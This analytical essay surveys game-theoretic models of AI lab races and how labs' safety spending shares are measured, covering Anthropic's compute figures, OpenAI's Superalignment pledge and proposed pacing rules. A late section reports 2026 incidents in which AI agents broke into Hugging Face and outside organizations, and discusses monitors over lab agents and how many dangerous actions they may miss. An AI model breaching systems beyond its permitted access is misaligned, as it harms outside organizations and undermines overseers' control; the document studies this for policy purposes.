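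The teams in this model race only once, and they get their capabilities by luck. Real labs buy much of their capability, so the lead that determines how cautious the winner is depends partly on what all the labs spent earlier.

### Cheaper compute and the size of the lead

In Jensen and colleagues' model, labs choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it. If a lab uses *X*ₚ of compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, then

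performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* / performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds that the lab doesn't cause a disaster, so a safety of 4 is an 80% chance of avoiding one. The constant *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Together, the two equations imply that safety rises with *X*ₛ^*α* and falls with *X*ₚ^(*θβ*). This resembles the hazard formula, with *θβ* in place of *a* and *α* in place of *b*.

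The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and every lab loses *d* if there is one. Jensen and colleagues repeatedly computed each lab's best response to the others until no lab could do better by changing its plans. They checked their conclusions at many parameter values but didn't prove them.

If the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer only when *α* is greater than *θβ*, that is, when increasing both kinds of compute in the same proportion improves a lab's safety. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a price cut leads every lab to double both kinds of compute. With *θ* = 0.5, each lab's odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19%. With *θ* = 2, they get 29% worse, even though every lab has doubled its safety compute and kept safety's share the same.

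Jensen and colleagues mention one piece of evidence on which case is realistic, a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models get larger. But that finding is about chatbots avoiding harmful answers, which is very different from a system not escaping its operators' control.

When only one lab gets cheaper compute, the effect depends on how far ahead it gets. A modest discount can make disaster more likely, but with a large enough discount the chance of disaster falls towards zero, because the other labs can barely compete and the leader can use its cheap compute for safety. Jensen explains in a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that evenly matched rivals are less safe than a dominant leader, and that a small lead can be especially bad because the lab behind may give up safety to catch up.

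This result depends on the prize being fixed. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't strictly true if labs value better AI for its own sake or want it sooner. Real labs earn more from better models, so a lab that had beaten all its rivals would still have a reason to keep improving its models.

They also ask which of two different labs would be the better one to help with a moderate discount.

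| How the labs differ | If any lab can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from its compute | Help the less productive lab if *θ* is low, the more productive one if it is high | Help the more productive lab if *θ* is above −1 |
| One thinks safety is much harder to achieve | No general answer | Help the lab that thinks safety is hard |
| One would lose more in a disaster | Help the lab with less to lose if *θ* is low; otherwise it depends | Mostly the same, with exceptions when *θ* is near zero |

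The surprising result in the last row comes from an example in which a careful lab regards a disaster as twice as bad as its rival does, and one of the two labs gets compute at half price. Giving the rival the discount is safer at every value of *θ* that Jensen and colleagues show. If the careful lab gets the discount, the rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the careful lab's extra safety may not make up for that. If the rival gets it, the rival is under less pressure to cut back, and the careful lab doesn't give up much safety in response.

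Which lab is safer to help can depend on the parameters. When safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, helping the careful lab is better at high values of *θ*. In another example, where one lab is twice as productive as the other, the safest policy at high *θ* is to give neither lab a discount. So a lab's greater concern about disaster isn't enough reason to fund it.

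### More labs and faster labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they can expect to lose more than they gain from building AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

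More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can fund both more safety work and faster development. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous.

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and a slower pace leads its competitors to slow down too. The firm's safety share influences rivals in this case only because its resources are limited, so whatever it puts into safety can't go toward speed. A lab whose budget doubles every few months can raise its safety share and speed up at the same time. The large lab in the opening section's growth case did both, which would give its rivals no reason to slow down.

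*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race between labs. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while the share for safety stays fixed at 5%.

| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
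|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The differences come from how much a month's delay has to reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. With *N* racing labs, the required reduction is

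*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the value at stake. With three labs, this comes to 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it would be only *r*, or 0.25%. A lab that slows down alone pays for its whole delay but removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove together, which raises the requirement to 0.75%. The other 7.5% is the fear of losing the prize.

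Gan also tests what happens if every lab has to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but the labs offset part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. They also offset part of the benefit of better safety research. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if no lab sped up, but it falls only to 66% because the labs do.

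These figures are illustrations, not predictions, and the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set *κ* so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on research, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race this hard. The model also assumes that labs earn nothing from customers during the period, which makes it easier for them to put 95% of their compute into research or almost none.

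In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This result goes against Anthropic's general practice of keeping its capabilities research private. But real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could read them too.

### When rivals hold back

Competitors can also restrain one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

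A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. If the hazard beyond the safe level is a constant *λ*, there are three possibilities:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms gain more from racing than they lose from the danger, and a safe pace can't last.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm does better to slow down for a while even when its rival won't, so permanent racing isn't stable.
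- In between, each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances faster, at *g* = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as given. But if shared safety research raises *g*, it makes it easier for rivals to slow down as well as making their models safer, which is another argument for the amount view.

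A firm that is ahead may even stop until its rival catches up, after which both advance at the safe pace. But if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leading firm would lose too much by waiting and won't stop, which is another reason to slow down early.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter labs from deploying AGI. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. If one waits, the other deploys, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Each player faces the same possible loss whether it waits or deploys, so the size of that loss doesn't affect its decision.

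Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's model, a player that waits changes only who causes the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting gives safety knowledge time to catch up, and the rival may wait too. A lab with a long lead is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case because it can lower the risk by stopping, while a lab with several rivals just behind it is closer to Tan's, unless the rivals stop too.

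The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find the least danger when teams know nobody's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind is tempted to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks away can build a big lead if its rival sees its internal AI models only after a long delay. At middling levels of risk, firms keep to the safe pace only if that delay is short enough. Labs compete repeatedly and keep strong AI models in-house for months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem more realistic here. That makes outside checks on unreleased AI models, such as METR's at Anthropic, more valuable.

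### A careful lab joins the race

If founders who are unusually worried about catastrophe start a lab to compete at the frontier, they might make the industry more careful by example. Amodei describes one way this could happen, in which job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) offers some support from simulations. The simulated developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them and go faster, and successful strategies spread through a network. The network makes little difference when every developer has about the same number of connections, but when a few have far more than the rest, unsafe development becomes less common in almost all the settings tested. The researchers conclude that influencing a small minority could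 shift everyone. But their populations had 100 to about 1,000 developers, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so the result is more relevant to smaller developers that copy the leaders than to the leaders themselves.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could make private firms more careful. Such a project would put safety ahead of speed, whereas a private lab that has to raise billions from investors can't easily accept coming last.

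The case against entry is that a new lab speeds everyone up. In Gan's calibration, going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Gan sets the hazard so that an extra lab adds no danger if every lab's research share stays the same, so the whole increase comes from labs racing harder. Because the labs are identical, the result doesn't show what would happen if the entrant were more careful than the others. Jensen and colleagues allow one lab to be more careful and find that strengthening it can backfire, but their model has no entry or exit.

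Suppose the small lab grows to $20 billion and still spends 40% of that on safety, so its safety spending rises 20-fold. Suppose also that the large lab reacts by moving $0.5 billion from safety to capabilities, and that both elasticities in the hazard formula are 1. If the labs share no safety research, the small lab is exactly as hazardous as before, but the large lab becomes about twice as hazardous, so the combined hazard nearly doubles. If they share all their safety research, the combined hazard falls by about three quarters.

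Growth at the small lab reduces the combined hazard if each lab can use more than about 7% of the other's safety research. If the large lab also doubles its capabilities spending to $38 billion, the threshold rises to about 22%. A careful lab can therefore do a lot of good despite the race effect, but only if its safety research works on other labs' models and those labs adopt it. The benefit comes entirely from the $8 billion it spends on safety. If it could do the same research without the $12 billion of capabilities work, it would help its rivals without giving them a reason to race.

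Rivals may not adopt a lab's safety research. Some people in AI safety argue that without regulation, new safety methods can put the least careful lab in the lead. Careful labs adopt the methods and lose time to extra tests and failed checks, so reckless labs that don't adopt them pull ahead. The reckless labs' better models attract more investment and help more with AI research, so the gap widens until the careful labs no longer matter.

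This argument assumes that safety methods slow a lab down. Some do, such as OpenAI's monitoring, which adds roughly 20% overhead. Others improve the product, as training on human ratings did. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative *θ*, and give the example of self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are safe. The danger is greatest for methods that cost a lot and customers never notice, such as controls on a lab's internal agents. Even for those methods, the people who make the argument mostly want governments to require them rather than see the research cut.

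### What labs' own rules say about rivals

Labs have changed their safety policies to account for competitors. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, removing its pledge to pause and adding a warning about the dangers of pausing alone.

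OpenAI's provision is an exception to the pattern that rivals ignore one another's safety efforts. OpenAI could lower its own safeguards if a competitor has a dangerous model without safeguards, but carelessness at a lab too weak to have such a model wouldn't count. The provision doesn't require OpenAI to respond to a competitor's high safety share.

A conditional rule isn't necessarily bad. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each will race forever if the other exceeds it. OpenAI's provision could work a little like this if competitors prefer a careful OpenAI to a careless one. An unconditional promise to pause, by contrast, lets rivals gain on the lab that pauses without slowing down themselves. But relaxing safeguards exposes the public to more danger, and OpenAI would relax them only after the competitor had released its system.

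A promise of restraint can slow rivals only if they believe it. Rodriguez notes that each company sets its own safety limits and can change them whenever it likes, and Anthropic's change shows how easily a company can drop a pledge.

Gan finds that even a lab that keeps its promise achieves much less alone than a rule for every lab would. When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. If the prize is large compared with the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, the rivals then have proportionately less to gain from more speed, and they slow down a little. If the prize is small, they speed up. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times the value each lab keeps.

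A lab that pauses while its rivals continue may also fall further behind as AI does more of the research. OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers, according to Rodriguez. A month's pause today would put OpenAI about a month behind. If a competitor could use AI to do all of its research, the same pause might set OpenAI back by several months of progress.

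## What share of what: the denominator and the published figures

A lab's promise to put more into safety is more useful to its rivals if they can check it against a number. The most detailed number so far is from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. Anthropic's figures also give shares of 12%, 4% or 2%, depending on which total is used as the denominator.

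### One week in July

The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic called its figure conservative. Soni, reporting for Reuters, explains that when compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, the company counted it as capabilities work.

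For research carried out by AI, safety's share was 12%. The 6% figure covers all research, including research by AI, so the two figures are not the low and high ends of one estimate. Together they imply that safety's share of the remaining research was below 6%. If AI agents used a quarter of Anthropic's research compute, for example, safety's share of the other three quarters would be 4%. The gap may arise because people still direct the largest training runs, which use a huge amount of compute for capabilities. Agents may also be better suited to safety problems with a clear score, like the ones Chen and colleagues gave them.

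When people repeat a percentage, they can easily leave out the total it refers to. Ghaffary reported that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". That sounds like a share of all the company's compute, and the term "safety monitoring" excludes most kinds of safety research.

To work out safety's share of all compute, we need to know how much compute goes to research. The best source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary filing that the company can still change. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. But Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026, so at least 62% and 73% went to other uses.

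If all of the remainder was research, 6% of it would be 3.7% of total compute based on the 2025 accounts and 4.4% based on the 2026 accounts. But the remainder also includes compute used by free users and by the company's own everyday use of Claude. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users lowers the 2026 figure to 4.0%.

| Total | Safety's share at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Compute for research done by AI | 12% |
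| All research compute | 6% |
| All compute | About 4% |
| All operating expenses | About 2%, leaving out safety staff |

The last two rows assume that the July week was typical of 2026. On the same assumption, safety received between $360 million and $390 million worth of compute in the first half of the year. Anthropic then spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, so at an unchanged 4% safety would have received almost $400 million in three months. The quarterly amount spent on safety would have roughly doubled, while its share of compute stayed the same.

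Safety's share of all compute can also change while its share of research compute stays the same. In the first half of 2025, paying customers used up to 44% of Anthropic's compute. If the company had put 6% of its research compute into safety then as well, safety's share of all compute would have risen from 3.4% to 4.4% in a year because customers' share fell. At OpenAI, by contrast, research and development fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan cites. A constant 6% of research compute would therefore have dropped from 4.5% of the total to 3%.

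Research compute is the better denominator for judging whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities work, because serving customers adds little to what the models can do. Total compute is better for judging what a lab gives up for safety, because a lab short of chips could have sold the compute it used for safety work.

To reach the third that Bengio and colleagues and Geoffrey Hinton asked for, Anthropic would have to multiply safety's share of research compute by between five and six, or its share of all compute by about eight. Bengio and colleagues were asking for a third of research budgets, though, which include salaries. Anthropic notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That is a fair point, but counting salaries can't close much of the gap.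 If a lab spends three times as much on research compute as on staff, as MiniMax does, and gives safety 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff, safety's share of the two together is still only about 8%.

A single week is also a small sample. Say a lab uses 6 units of compute a week for safety and 94 for capabilities, then starts a training run that uses another 50 a week. Safety's share falls from 6% to 4% until the run ends, even though the safety work hasn't changed. A lab that could choose which week to report would pick one between runs. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and have outside evaluators inside the company monitor them, which would make it harder to pick a favorable week.

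A lab may also want to give different impressions to different readers. Investors may prefer to hear that safety costs little, while regulators and recruits may prefer to hear that the company spends a lot on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing downplays the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. A standard method of counting safety spending would make it harder to tailor the figures to the reader, but Anthropic acknowledges that none exists.

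### OpenAI's 20%

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing power. That would be a much bigger commitment, because OpenAI's compute has grown enormously since 2023 and the promise covered only what it had secured by then.

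The size of the pledge depends on how one reads it. The generous reading is that OpenAI would reserve a fifth of its 2023 capacity for safety and keep it running for four years. The less generous reading is that it would spread a fifth of one year's compute over the four years. The table shows both, assuming total compute triples every year, roughly as OpenAI's compute spending has.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute (first year = 100) | Safety's share, generous reading | Safety's share, stingy reading |
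|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

A promise of 20% of each year's compute would have been worth ten times the generous reading and forty times the stingy one. (If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge was worth more than the table suggests.)

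A team with four years to solve one problem might reasonably ask for a fixed amount of compute, regardless of what else the company was doing. But OpenAI stated the amount as a fraction, which made it sound like a lasting share. It also didn't say how much compute the fraction came to, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether the team was getting it.

Within a year, according to the column in Mint, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that the team's compute had never come close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI could have answered that most of the compute was due later in the four years, but with the team gone,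 it was no longer clear who would have used it.

### Counting people and papers

Where labs don't publish their spending, outsiders have counted what is visible, such as staff. In March 2026, after OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give numbers for their safety staff, the Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, at most about 3.4% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees.

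The count probably has errors in both directions. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who had taken part in programmes that pay for reported flaws. Some of these people would not normally count as employees, so they may be in the 373 but not in the 11,000. Glass.ai also included work to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which is valuable but has little to do with an AI escaping human control. It could easily have missed researchers who keep no public profile.

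OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better one. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work, and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" how many spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI.

Anthropic's later compute figure gives some support to its objection. If safety research relies more on people than other research does, safety's share of research staff should be above its 6% share of research compute. But 119 people would be 6% of the company only if Anthropic employed about 2,000. It had around 5,300 employees by the end of September, though it was growing fast and would have had fewer in March. So either Glass.ai missed many people or the company total is misleading because it includes staff in sales, law and accounts, and probably both are true. Safety researchers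 as a share of all researchers would be a more informative measure, but counting them would need the labs' help.

Even an accurate head count is a poor measure of what the staff achieve. According to the column, DeepMind had about 4,000 staff, but a core group of around 12 did much of its work on protein folding. The column uses this as an example of modest effort earning great publicity, but the work won a Nobel Prize. If 0.3% of a company's staff can do that, a safety team of 3% might be enough or far too small, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

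*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), published online in January, counted publications instead: 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then sorted the publications into safety and everything else and fitted a curve over time for each lab. Safety's share had clearly fallen at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety, but had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind.

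The study acknowledges several weaknesses. It counts a short blog post the same as a long paper, and it notes that DeepMind's index of papers is less selective than a company's front page. It also suggests that Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, if the people who build products such as its coding tool have begun to publish more. The count also left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research.

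The total is again the bigger problem. Labs keep most of their work on frontier capabilities private and are freer to publish safety research. A lab that kept all its capabilities research secret and published one safety paper a year would have a safety share of 100%. If it then published some of its capabilities work, its share would fall. DeepMind has the opposite problem, since it publishes a lot of science unrelated to its frontier models, and every such paper lowers its safety share.

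None of these methods helps much with small labs. MiniMax and Z.ai published accounts that separate research compute from the cost of serving customers, but Epoch AI's breakdown of them has no line for safety. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, set out to develop safety and capabilities together, so even a full set of accounts wouldn't settle what share of its spending goes to safety. The company could claim that nearly all of it does, while a sceptic could answer that nearly all of it goes to building superintelligence.

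### What goes in the safety column

Much of the work at larger labs raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Under the rule Anthropic applied in July 2026, even training on human ratings, which the company defended as safety research in 2023, would count as capabilities work if it served safety and capabilities equally. Suppose a lab puts 6% of its research compute into work that is mainly for safety and another 10% into work that serves both equally. Its safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 11% if it counts half of the shared work as safety, and 16% if it counts all of it.

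Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider where to draw this line in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* because they want to limit the compute that labs use for capabilities. They conclude that no classification can identify exactly which work will improve capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than leave real capabilities work outside the limit. They also think it matters little how work that uses hardly any compute is classified.

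Their second rule makes sense for slowing down capabilities but would measure safety badly. A researcher who spends six months working out why a model's written reasoning can't be trusted may use almost no compute. Leaving that work out barely changes the capabilities total, but it could remove a large part of the safety effort. A lab could therefore report its capabilities compute accurately and still have no good figure for safety.

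The safety share of staff time also depends on what is counted. Take a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work only on safety and 400 others spend a tenth of their time on it. Counting only the full-time safety staff gives a share of 5%, while counting hours gives 9%. When Anthropic says that safety is part of every key team's work, it is describing something like those 400 people. But any lab can say this, and an outsider cannot tell an engineer who spends every Friday looking for dangerous behaviour from one who attended a single safety training course.

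How monitoring is classified may matter even more. Anthropic's examples of safety work in July were all research or testing, and it isn't obvious that a system for watching the company's own agents belongs with them. That system is large. According to Mint's report on Anthropic's measurements, it checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 to people.

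If a lab had OpenAI's overhead, monitoring a third of its research compute would take more compute than all the safety work in Anthropic's 6%. Filters on customers' requests raise the same question of whether to count them as safety. In an example disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the filters use as much compute as all research outside capabilities, so counting them would double the safety figure.

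Whether to include monitoring depends on what the share is for. Someone asking whether a lab's agents are under control should include it, while someone judging how much the lab adds to safety knowledge should leave most of it out.

### The 2026 breaches as a test

If spending more on safety makes a lab less dangerous, labs that spend more should have fewer serious incidents, other things being equal. The first incidents to count came in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cites its recent cybersecurity incidents to investors as an example of what can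 go wrong when AI acts on its own.

There have been far too few breaches to conclude that Anthropic's safety spending doesn't work, or that money makes no difference because both labs had breaches. Suppose one lab has four breaches in a year and another has one. Even if each breach were equally likely to happen at either lab, five breaches would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time. A year without breaches doesn't prove much either, because a lab that averaged three a year would still have none in about one year in twenty.

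These calculations assume that the breaches were independent, which they may not have been. If the same mistake in setting up a test let models into three organizations, that is closer to one failure than to three. The Hugging Face attack could likewise be counted as one incident, or as many because many agents took part.

Labs also differ in how many chances their models get to cause trouble. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If another lab's agents made a tenth as many and had half as many breaches, its rate of breaches per decision would be five times as high. Comparing these rates would correct for the difference in volume, but it again requires choosing what to count in the total, because a routine file edit and an attack on a test server both count as decisions, though only the attack is likely to lead to a break-in.

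Rates of blocked actions are hard to interpret. Anthropic's monitors stopped about one decision in 47,000, which could mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitors missed most of the dangerous actions they tried.

The spending data are even weaker. Anthropic has published a figure for one week, and OpenAI has published no overall share. Even with perfect figures for four labs, a match between spending and safety wouldn't mean much. There are 24 ways to rank four labs, so any one measure has about a 4% chance of matching the ranking by breaches through luck. Someone who tried five unrelated measures, with different totals and different definitions of safety, would have almost a one in five chance of finding at least one perfect match.

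Incidents can also lead to more safety spending, as when OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face attack. A comparison of labs at the end of 2026 might therefore find that those with the worst incidents were spending the most on safety, which could be misread as evidence that safety spending causes incidents.

The money that would have prevented these breaches may not be in any safety budget. A badly configured test, such as one where somebody left a connection open, is partly a failure of ordinary engineering, and the people who isolate test machines from the internet may work in security or infrastructure. This work is also separate from research on whether models would deceive the lab, and a lab could succeed at either one while failing at the other.

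## Rules on shares, amounts and capabilities compute

A regulator could turn each of the three views into a rule: a minimum share for safety, a minimum amount, or a limit on capabilities spending. The table applies a version of each rule to the two invented labs, keeping their budgets fixed.

| Rule | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of spending goes to safety | Safety rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, and capabilities spending falls from $19 billion to $15 billion | Already complies |
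| At least $1 billion a year goes to safety | Already complies | Has nothing left for capabilities |
| At most 20% of spending goes to capabilities | Capabilities spending falls from $19 billion to $4 billion | Capabilities spending falls from $0.6 billion to $0.2 billion |

If the pace of research rises with the square root of spending, the minimum share slows the large lab by about 11%. A lab that can raise more money can avoid this slowdown by keeping its $19 billion for capabilities and adding $5.3 billion for safety. If its budget then grows with safety's share constant at 25%, and the elasticities in the hazard formula are 1 and 0.5, its hazard returns to its original level once its budget is eight times as large. At fourfold growth a year, that takes 18 months. The lab could comply at even lower cost by relabeling $4 billion of work that makes the product both safer and better, without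 changing any experiments.

The minimum amount lets the large lab quadruple its capabilities spending without spending more on safety, and gives the small lab a reason to grow. To spend $1 billion on safety at its present share of 40%, the small lab would need a budget of $2.5 billion, and would then spend $1.5 billion on capabilities instead of $0.6 billion. A fixed sum makes most sense for work with a fixed cost, such as testing for weapons knowledge, but the law can simply require that work. Amodei's proposals for legislation do this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it.

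The limit on capabilities more than halves the large lab's pace. It also slows the small lab by 42%, although the small lab's models may be too weak to do much harm. Because the limit is a share of the total budget, the large lab can spend $19 billion on capabilities again once that budget reaches $95 billion, which takes less than 14 months at fourfold growth. A limit in dollars would hold for longer, though better algorithms and cheaper chips would gradually weaken it.

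### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can catch up. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways to do this. One is to set minimum shares of a company's compute for serving outside customers and for safety research, for example 70% and 25%. Those minimums would leave at most 5% for capabilities, so together they would strictly limit capabilities compute.

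The project expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, since most research is probably a mix of both. It would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute, with limited exceptions, and have auditors check this. A company that used this compute for capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities, and would rise to 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capabilities progress.

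Publication would also fix one of the main weaknesses of the amount view, which is that a lab may keep what it learns to itself. But it could make the research worse, because a company that doesn't want its best algorithms to leak may run its safety experiments on older or simpler systems, whose problems may not be the ones that matter. The project would let researchers ask the auditors for permission to redact more, and says it isn't sure how much openness is best.

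The minimum for customers also has loopholes. An outside firm could buy access to a lab's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the lab. This would count as serving customers even though it is really capabilities research. A lab could also train on its customers' conversations. The project proposes banning both practices and relying on auditors and whistleblowers to catch cheating. A lab that expects the rule could still generate its data before the rule takes effect.

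A constant share also provides most of its extra time while models are relatively weak. The project would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. This is some reason to doubt the case for slowing down early, which relied on the low risk of waiting before models become dangerous. Whether it is better to slow down early or later depends on how much of the safety research needs the stronger models.

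The project would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three labs at that ceiling for 18 months would have a combined chance of catastrophe of about 42%. The project calls its threshold "enormously high" in one sense, and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A risk limit would reward a lab for safety measures that don't appear in any budget, such as choosing a slower but safer design. But it would work only if the assessors were competent and could resist pressure from the companies, whereas auditors can check a compute share without judging how dangerous a model is.

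### Gan's model and who gives up the compute

If the law sets a minimum only for safety, a lab can take the compute from its customers and continue its capabilities research at full speed. Gan asks when that is the best choice. His model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. This period lasts 18 months if the lab keeps its starting split of 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers can lose at most about 2.1 months' worth of services, measured at the period's average level, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

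The hazard has the form

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−*K*)

where *K* is the lab's accumulated safety knowledge. Each month adds

0.086 × (½ + ½√(*s*/5%))

to *K*, where *s* is safety's share of compute. At a share of 5%, the hazard at any given capability level and pace halves about every eight months. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute. It comes from sources such as studying models already in use.

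The second formula does not depend on the lab's size. If we read the invented labs' budgets as compute, the small lab, with its 40% share, learns almost twice as fast as the large lab despite doing less than half as much safety work. Someone who holds the amount view will find this absurd, but it is less strange if a lab mostly has to learn about its own models and a larger programme produces more that needs understanding.

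Gan compares several plans that cost customers the same.

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, with safety at 5% | 75% |
| Safety at 14.8% throughout, with customers giving up the compute | 58% |
| Safety above a third at first and back to 5% halfway to the final capability level, with customers giving up the compute | 51% |
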